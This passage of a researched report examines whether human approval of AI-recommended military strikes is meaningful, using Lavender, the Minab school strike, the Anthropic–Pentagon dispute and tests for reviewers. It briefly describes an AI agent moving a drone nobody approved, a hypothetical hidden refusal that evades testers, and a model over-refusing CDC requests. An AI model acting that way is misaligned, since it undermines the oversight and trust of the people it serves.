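A person who approves a strike controls it only if they have time to examine the target, information that could reveal a mistake, and the authority to refuse. Critics argue that fast targeting takes away the time, and that officers get their information through software that has already made a recommendation, so they can still reject a target but have little basis for doing so. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, warned during the Iran war that approval could become "a mere formality", Klare reports. If that happened, a military could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop for every strike even though nobody was really deciding.

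### Time to check a target

If one person reviews each target once, the number of reviewers who must be at work at any moment is

targets per day × minutes per review ÷ 1,440.

Reviewing 1,000 targets a day at 20 minutes each would take about 14 people working at all times. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in about five and a half hours. The table shows how many reviewers would be needed at any one time for the average rate in Iran, the first day's rate, and the highest rate that officials have claimed.

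| Targets per day | 20 seconds each | 90 seconds each | 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 13.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 69.4 |

Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for 20 minutes each would take 14 qualified officers at a time, or 42 across three eight-hour shifts. The United States can certainly find that many, so a high strike rate doesn't force anyone into 20-second checks, but longer checks use up some of the staff savings. The 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell had about 20 people. If they covered a day in three shifts and did nothing but review, they would have less than ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets, so a cell that small couldn't do 20-minute reviews at that rate.

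Staff can check fixed targets long before the strike, so an officer who approves one in 20 seconds may only be confirming that nothing has changed. This is the best reply to the worry about time, and it is reasonable if someone has looked at the target recently. A careful review from ten years ago won't show a school that opened last year. Preparation also helps much less with a target like the launcher, which nobody had seen until that morning.

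An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, describes a hypothetical case in which an officer receives an AI recommendation from an allied force and has 90 seconds to decide. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the officer has never met, have spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The target has therefore received more scrutiny than the 90 seconds alone would suggest, but the officer can't tell in that time whether the staff's work was any good.

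### What the reviewer sees

An officer may see a recommended target with a confidence score of 0.94 and assume that 94 of every 100 such recommendations are correct. The score may only mean that the image strongly resembles the software's training examples. When real targets are rare, most such matches can still be wrong. The officer would need the image and the model's record on similar targets to judge whether the recommendation is right.

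Defenders of the software reply that officers have always received filtered information, and used to get less of it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, though he opposes letting a machine make the decision.

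His case is good evidence that human reports can agree and still be wrong. It doesn't show that software would have found a contradiction, since he doesn't identify one in the data available at the time. The information that reaches an officer is probably better on average than in 2009, but an officer who sees only a summary may be less able to notice the exceptions.

Several reviewers at different stages can catch wrong targets that a single reviewer would miss. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), American reviews have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If three reviewers each miss 20 percent of wrong targets, and their mistakes are independent, fewer than 1 percent of wrong targets get past all three. If all three rely on the same outdated record,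 they will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding reviewers helps very little.

### Authority to refuse

An officer in the loop always has the formal power to refuse, and The Cove's article ends with a reminder to readers that they can say no. Refusing is harder when a commander has asked for 1,000 strikes by tomorrow, an ally has done the work, and the officer's only reason is a vague doubt.

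Legal advisers can support an officer who has doubts. The Cove's article proposes that the adviser ask the commander five questions before a strike. One is whether the target is lawful on the evidence they hold apart from the AI's recommendation. This question is very useful because a commander who can't answer it is relying on the software alone. Another is what the commander would check with ten more seconds. But the adviser in the 2:47 scenario has only 30 seconds, or six for each question and answer, so the questions could easily become a formality too.

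Legal advice probably protects civilians better when it comes earlier, for example when lawyers agree in advance which evidence a certain kind of target requires. Then, if a required image is missing, the strike is delayed without the officer having to win an argument in the final minute.

### Experiments on trust in machines

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that warned them of problems. The computer was usually right, but it gave no warning of a few problems. Students with the computer caught 59 percent of those problems, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it in about two thirds of cases. They had the correct information and had learned that the instruments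 were reliable, so better access to evidence alone wouldn't have prevented these errors.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, more than 500 people briefly saw images, classified them as enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their answers, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance. The participants were students and members of the public, and they couldn't look at the image again. A targeting officer usually can, so the experiments mainly show what happens when someone has to review a decision from memory.

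*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) is the largest study, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too suspicious of it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

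Horowitz and Kahn's findings suggest that a one-day course in AI could make officers worse reviewers than no course at all. But the study compared people who already had different amounts of knowledge and didn't train anyone, so a course might work better than the findings imply.

People can also trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasts. In *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, Macdonald and Schneider (2019) surveyed several hundred American soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground and found that they preferred crewed aircraft to drones, especially when troops were under fire. Those drones had human pilots, however, so the survey measured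 distrust of remote aircraft rather than of AI.

People tend to trust a machine until they see it fail, and then trust it too little. Targeting officers seldom learn that a target they approved was wrong, so they may never see the failures that would make them more careful. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* also reports researchers' concern that people who leave analysis to software for long enough become worse at catching its mistakes.

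The newer evidence from military users is more limited. The DASH rounds of 2025 used real crews, but the published results cover the quality of the plans and not how often crews accepted bad ones. Colonel Bell's decision in 2026 to keep AI out of his brigade's tactical planning shows that officers sometimes refuse a tool. Whether he trusted it too little or the right amount depends on how good its plans would have been.

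### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm the target was a man, although the army knew about 10 percent of the names were wrong.

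If those figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that the target was a man might catch cases where a militant's phone now belonged to his sister, but not cases where it belonged to his brother. Reviewing the whole list this way would have taken about 206 hours. At twenty minutes per name, it would have taken about 12,300 hours, or roughly 26 eight-hour days for 60 officers, which is a lot of work but possible for an army at war.

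The army denies this account. It acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, according to The Cove, and called the reported figures "baseless in fact". It also said that analysts must independently check whether a person is a lawful target. Both sides could be partly right, because orders may have required an independent check while some units, under pressure in the first weeks of the war, may have spent only 20 seconds on it.

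Later reporting has revealed more about the conditions in which strikes were approved than about the reported 20-second reviews. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that the Israeli army had loosened its rules at the start of the war in Gaza, letting officers risk up to 20 civilians in a single strike. This makes hurried reviews more plausible but doesn't confirm how long they took. In a January 2025 article for RUSI, a British defence institute, Peter Layton cited the 20-second checks as an example of automation bias. He was interpreting the reported figure, so his article isn't a second source for it.

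The evidence is better that Israel's software greatly increased the supply of targets. A former chief of staff of its armed forces said one system could produce about 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year, according to Tech Brew. The army hasn't published how long reviewers spent on each name or how many names they rejected, though those figures could settle much of the argument over Lavender.

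### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that the provincial governor put the time at 10:45 a.m., an hour after the war began.

There is no final count of the dead. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168, and the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human-rights organisation, told the United Nations in March that at least 175 people had died. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports a UN mission's combined total of at least 178 deaths for Minab and a second strike that day in the town of Lamerd. It puts the deaths in Lamerd at 22, leaving at least 156 at the school.

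The explanation with the strongest evidence is an outdated record. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed it as a military site. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

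The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing the New York Times, says targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that didn't show the school. Images that old would date from early 2019 and should have shown the school if they were sharp enough, since the walls were up by 2017. The images may have been somewhat older than reported, or the staff may have failed to recognise what was in them. These explanations imply different failures, and no public information establishes which is right.

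The UN mission's account adds another cause. It found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both causes could be true, because a report of a commander would seem more credible if the database already listed the building as military.

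There is little evidence that any software malfunctioned. The UN experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so a fault in the missiles' guidance is unlikely. No source reports that an image detector mistook the school for something else. The site was already misclassified when it was entered into Maven, which recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. A program that ranks a Revolutionary Guard building highly in a war against Iran may be working as its developers intended, even if the record identifying the building is false.

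Officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times anonymously that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. Whether the check would have saved the school depends on whether it could have accessed the analyst's 2019 note or a recent photograph.

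The human check failed, and officials involved in the investigation describe several missed chances. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine, if not mandatory.

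Over 20 working days, the cut would have reduced the time available to examine each of 1,000 targets from 96 minutes with ten people to less than ten minutes with one. But the officials also said that commanders had chosen not to involve the group in planning, so a larger team might not have seen the list either. It is also unclear whether the group's usual checks would have raised doubts about the school.

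Which image the reviewers had may have mattered more than how long they had to study it. A reviewer could probably have noticed the playground in the 2018 image within a minute, but could have spent an hour on an image from before the school was built and found nothing wrong.

According to Klare, who considered AI's role unclear, officials told the New York Times in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and blamed human error. The officials quoted in September said that staff had relied on AI too much. Both accounts can be true, because skipping a check in the mistaken belief that the software has done it is a human error. The public evidence indicates that an outdated record led to the strike and that misplaced trust in Maven probably contributed. It doesn't establish that AI chose the school or that a person would have spared it without AI.

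Most of this comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon hasn't released its report. Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. By September it had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff they planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence acts in both chambers of Congress would require the Pentagon to release it. By early December, there were no reports that it had done so.

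### Who answers for a wrong strike

The officer who approves a strike is legally responsible for that decision and can't shift the blame to a program. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. An officer who made a reasonable check and was still deceived by a false record hasn't necessarily committed a crime, but one who approved the target without checking has a much weaker defense.

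Commanders can also be held responsible for violations by their subordinates. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, require them to prevent, stop and report such violations. They are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a violation, and they didn't take feasible steps to prevent or stop it. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty, but The Cove treats the principle as customary law, which binds states that haven't joined.

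The rule fits AI imperfectly. A program isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so there may be no underlying violation for the commander to answer for. But commanders do control how people use the program. If a commander learns that reviewers approve targets in 20 seconds and that one in ten of those targets is wrong, and changes nothing, the case against that commander no longer depends on how the software works.

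An analyst knew in 2019 that the site in Minab had changed, but the people who approved the strike may never have seen the analyst's note. If they hadn't, it would be hard to prove that any one of them knew the building was a school. The UN mission nonetheless concluded that the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which it considered a war crime. The mission was judging a state, whereas a court trying an individual would need evidence of what that person knew. The mission's report isn't legally binding, and Gulf News reports that the White House and the State Department rejected it.

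A state can also be responsible under international law, and owe compensation, even if no one goes to prison. The American government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

Some members of Congress wanted Hegseth to answer for the strike personally. On 9 November Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against him, one of which blamed the strike on his dismantling of protections for civilians, according to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?*. Hegseth called the effort "political spectacle". The next day the House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, effectively killing it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Seven of the eight articles concerned other matters,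 including the legality of the war, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the school strike.

The supplier's responsibility depends partly on its contract. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of Maven's data, but that users often expect more from a tool than the contract promises. Showing every reviewer a plain list of what the software doesn't check would make that misunderstanding less likely, and would make it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that they thought the software had done those checks.

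### How to tell whether a reviewer really decided

The simplest thing to record is how long each reviewer spends on a target. If the evidence includes a 40-second video and the reviewer approves the target after 20 seconds, they didn't watch the whole video. A long review proves less, because the reviewer may have been doing something else, so the software should also record which images and reports they opened.

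Refusal rates are useful only alongside the error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who refuse 20 have missed at least 80 wrong targets. Reviewers who refuse 100 may have caught them all, but if they refused at random, they caught about 10 and rejected about 90 good targets. A commander who saw only the number of refusals couldn't tell careful review from random refusal, and one who demanded a higher number might get more random refusals.

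Trainers can use planted errors to test whether reviewers control decisions or only approve them. They put targets they know to be wrong into an exercise, without telling the reviewers which ones, and count how many the reviewers catch. To be 95 percent confident that a group misses fewer than one in ten, trainers need it to catch 29 out of 29, since a group that missed one in ten would do that less than 5 percent of the time. The errors should include some like Minab, in which the label, coordinates and ranking all agree and only the date of the image reveals the mistake. Trainers should also plant real targets that the software has wrongly dismissed, to find out whether reviewers trust it too little or never look at what it leaves out.

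Another test is to give some reviewers the raw evidence without the recommendation. If they approve 70 percent of a set of targets and similar reviewers who see the recommendation approve 98 percent, the recommendation is causing many of the approvals. The additional approvals might be correct, so the trainers still need to know which targets were real.

The Cove's article proposes several routines that would leave records. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. Strikes with a high risk to civilians would need a second person's approval. Afterwards, units would record which model they had used and how they had verified the target. The article also raises the question of whether lawyers should review a decision-support system again whenever its supplier retrains or replaces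 the model.

The date of the newest image would have been the most useful item to read aloud for Minab. An officer who heard that the image was seven years old might have asked for a newer one. But after forty targets in an hour, an officer may acknowledge the date without taking it in, and planting errors as a test is the only way to detect this before a real error gets through.

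## Suppliers' limits on the use of language models in weapons

Armed forces and governments set the checks described so far, and can tighten or drop them. A company that supplies a language model can add its own limits. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon included limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop them. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a security risk. By the end of September 2026, two courts had issued opposite rulings on that label.

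### How a supplier can limit its model

The simplest limit is a contract or usage policy in which the customer agrees not to use the model in certain ways. The terms can be precise enough to let an officer use the model to rank possible launchers, but forbid connecting the ranking to a battery that fires without approval. This limit works only if the customer keeps its word, or if the supplier finds out that it hasn't.

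A supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests. This works even when nobody at the company is monitoring its use, but the model can judge a request only by the text it receives. A request to rank ten vehicles looks the same whether an officer will check the answer or a program will send it straight to a missile battery. Refusing all such requests would deny the officer a useful tool, while answering them all would not prevent the automated use. Refusals can also block harmless work. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, until the company and its partners fixed the problem.

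A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can monitor requests, block some of them, replace the model or cut the customer off. It loses most of that power when the customer runs a copy on a classified network.

Judge Rita Lin's decision in one of Anthropic's two cases, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), gives the best public account of what a supplier can still do once its model is deployed. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, its language model, and could not alter a deployed copy or shut it down. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the program couldn't intervene. To update Claude, the company had to train a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before anyone used it. Much of this comes from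 a declaration by an Anthropic executive, but the government offered no evidence against it.

Anthropic's two limits therefore existed only in its contract. The Pentagon needed the company's signature to remove them, but Anthropic would have learned of a violation only if someone inside the Pentagon or at a contractor had reported it.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the military had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always contained the two limits, and the Pentagon had still given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

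The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

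The two positions differed in substance because US policy doesn't ban lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's clause would have let it use Claude to choose targets for a drone with no operator, once senior officials had approved the weapon. Anthropic's limit would have ruled that out, but it didn't affect Claude's work in the Maven Smart System, where people approved the strikes. An officer could have approved a recommendation after 20 seconds without violating the limit.

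Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it. The company's main reason for the limit on surveillance was its concern that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The dispute worsened when an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, and defence officials took the question as a sign that the company might interfere. Press reports that Anthropic put into the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

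Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic didn't accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or consider invoking the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

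Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later, and told every military contractor to end all commercial dealings with the company. The government later conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to order that boycott.

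American forces used Claude in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. Its use there supports both sides to some extent. Commanders had come to depend on a tool whose supplier disagreed with them, which is what worried the Pentagon. But a department that believed the supplier might sabotage the software would hardly have wanted to keep using it in a war. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

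### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, therefore wasn't reviewing Lin's decision when it ruled for the Pentagon.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
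| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That definition concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system, and a supplier does neither by openly insisting on a contract term. But she stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

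Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't reach deployed models, the government dropped that argument and argued instead that the company might hide something in a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public.

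The D.C. Circuit applied different wording, from a 2018 law that covers technology someone could "manipulate" to affect how it works. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Judge Gregory Katsas counted that as manipulation. He saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the definition depended only on the company's actions, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the court relied on Anthropic's control over training and updates, and on past refusals that the company had since resolved.

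Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Law & Crime, *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*).

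Under the majority's reading, nearly all suppliers of commercial language models could count as manipulating their products, because they train most of these models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to show a risk to national security in each case, but a supplier couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its refusals were public and well meant. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

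The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude. Lin's decision doesn't help Anthropic with this second designation.

On 13 October the company asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request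 because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Also on 20 November, Michael said on CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description of the terms is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. RedState, which is not hostile to the administration, reports that Anthropic allowed weapons development and barred only lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

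### Other suppliers and NSPM-11

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day he lost a customer, so his remark is poor evidence of what the safety layer does. The Pentagon has also made agreements with SpaceX and with Google, which left Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018. If officials follow Hegseth's January order, all of these contracts must allow any lawful use.

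A contract that mentions autonomous weapons can still allow any lawful use, so the exact wording matters. Suppose a supplier announces that its model may not direct a weapon "where law or policy requires human control". This limit is much weaker than Anthropic's, though it sounds similar, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target. Under this contract, the model could probably direct a drone that senior officials had approved to hunt launchers by itself. The Pentagon could also loosen the restriction by changing its own policy, without asking the supplier.

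NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026 that also ordered the update of the directive, has terms on suppliers that disable, degrade or restrict their systems. A company that shut off a model during a battle would disable it, and one that knowingly delivered a worse replacement would degrade it. Few people would defend either. A company that sells a model but forbids two uses restricts it, even if it has no technical means of enforcing the limits. If "restrict" covers limits that both sides agreed to in a contract, the memorandum goes far beyond protecting troops from sabotage and settles the argument with Anthropic in the government's favour.

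### Who should decide what a model may do

The first argument for the government is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law or cut off money, whereas Amodei was not elected. Commanders also answer in court for unlawful attacks, but a supplier isn't held responsible if soldiers die because it forbade a lawful one. Finally, the Pentagon buys from many companies, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, a targeting officer might need a lawyer to work out which model could be used for which request.

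Militaries also need suppliers they can depend on. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad idea, because a ship's crew with 15 seconds to stop a missile can't call a company in San Francisco. But nobody needs a language model to fire the ship's Phalanx gun, and a force that wants to use a model for a forbidden purpose can usually learn of the limit months ahead and buy a different one.

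The first argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know their products. A crane maker states the heaviest load its crane can lift, and a customer who wants to lift more has to buy another crane. Amodei made roughly this argument when he told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail, not from second-guessing military operations.

The comparison with a crane maker's load limit works only for limits based on reliability. Crane makers rarely justify a load limit by their values, but Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A better model should eventually remove an objection to autonomous weapons based on Claude's mistakes, but no test result will remove an objection based on principle. Companies may refuse work on principle too, but their technical knowledge then gives them no special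 authority on the moral question.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may switch. They disagree mainly over what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms. Ending a contract leaves both sides free, but barring contractors from using the company's products in their military work heavily penalizes it for refusing, and other suppliers will notice. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Several of them served under Democratic presidents,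 but that doesn't affect the merits of their argument.

### What would show that a model is fit

Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely choose targets. Anthropic bases its judgement on its own training and tests of the model, which it knows better than any outsider does. It says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so its judgement is probably sincere. It could still be wrong, and a reputation for caution has some commercial value.

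The Pentagon's argument in court is hard to reconcile with its demand. At the hearing, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon distrust the supplier, but it is at least as good a reason not to let the model pick targets alone. The Pentagon could reply that it would test any weapon before using it, but then it could also test new versions of Claude for hidden changes.

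Testing either thing thoroughly takes many trials. If testers see no errors in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that a model picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 times, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. To rule out a harmful refusal that occurs once in 10,000 requests, they need about 30,000. The trials also have to resemble the real task. Some of Maven's image models did far worse in jungle than in desert, and 3,000 perfect trials in desert would not have predicted their performance in jungle. A supplier that wanted to hide a refusal could also tie it to a situation the testers never thought of.

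What a test shows depends on the task the testers choose. In a war game, a language model can play a commander or a head of government, and researchers can count how often it escalates. This helps them judge its advice in a crisis, especially if human officers play the same scenario and researchers repeat it with small changes in wording. It reveals very little about whether the model can tell a launcher from a milk tanker. Colonel Bell's complaint about three-dimensional space is closer to that problem, but it comes from a single exercise. A good test would give the model the actual feeds, including old records and decoys, and count the civilian vehicles it chose as targets and the launchers it missed.

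### Agents that carry out several steps

An AI agent is a model that can use other software to carry out a task in several steps. Claude can work as an agent. Lin notes in the order that the risk of skewed or mistaken output grows when a model acts with little or no supervision.

An officer might tell an agent to find out what is under the trees and prepare a strike. The agent moves a second drone for a better view, searches old records, labels the object a launcher, picks a battery, estimates the harm to people nearby and sends the coordinates to the crew's screen. It then requests the officer's approval. Nothing fires without that approval, so a human is in the loop, but the agent has already chosen which evidence to collect and which to leave out. Moving the drone, which nobody approved, may also have left a convoy elsewhere without cover.

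Small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps of a task right about 82 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, the figure is 36 percent. A good agent may notice and correct some of its mistakes, which would raise these figures. But it may also build on an early mistake, so that a wrong label in the third step makes everything after it look consistent.

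Directive 3000.09 is poorly suited to such an agent. As with Maven, the rules that apply depend on how closely the software is connected to the battery. A change of permissions could turn an agent from a planning tool into part of an autonomous weapon without any change to its code. Reviewers might also examine the agent only with the battery, and it could later be given control of six drones.

Reviewers could examine the permissions instead. For each agent, they would list every program it can operate and mark the actions that need a person, such as selecting a target, moving an armed drone or sending an order to fire. They would repeat the review whenever the agent gained a new connection to a weapon or a new language model, since suppliers replace the whole model and the replacement may behave differently in steps that nobody meant to change. The Senate's draft rule that autonomous weapons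 must record the data and logic behind their choice of targets would help if the record started with the agent's first step rather than with the launch.

A supplier's ban on lethal autonomous warfare clearly covers an agent that fires by itself, but it is less clear whether it covers one that does everything else and then asks a tired officer to approve the strike by tapping the screen. The contract could specify which steps a person must take, but on a classified network the supplier would still have to trust the customer to comply.

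## Other states' positions, the Geneva talks and nuclear weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds only American forces, and a supplier's terms bind only its customers. Other governments have their own standards, most of them shorter and vaguer than the American directive. Diplomats in Geneva have also tried for more than ten years to agree on rules for all countries.

### What five other governments require

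A useful way to test each standard is to apply it to an officer who sends a drone to search twenty square kilometres for launchers and never sees the launcher it attacks. US policy could allow this after the senior reviews.

Britain's defence ministry requires "appropriate human oversight" of military AI. Its wider policy refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove. At the last session of expert talks in Geneva, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, a British delegate explained what this means for weapons. A person must judge whether an attack's expected effects are lawful, but people are "only one facet" of the controls, which can also come from the weapon's design or from limits on where it operates. The statement is from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic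 transcript, not an official record. Under this approach, a British officer could probably send the drone after studying the area. The policy sets no minimum level of human involvement.

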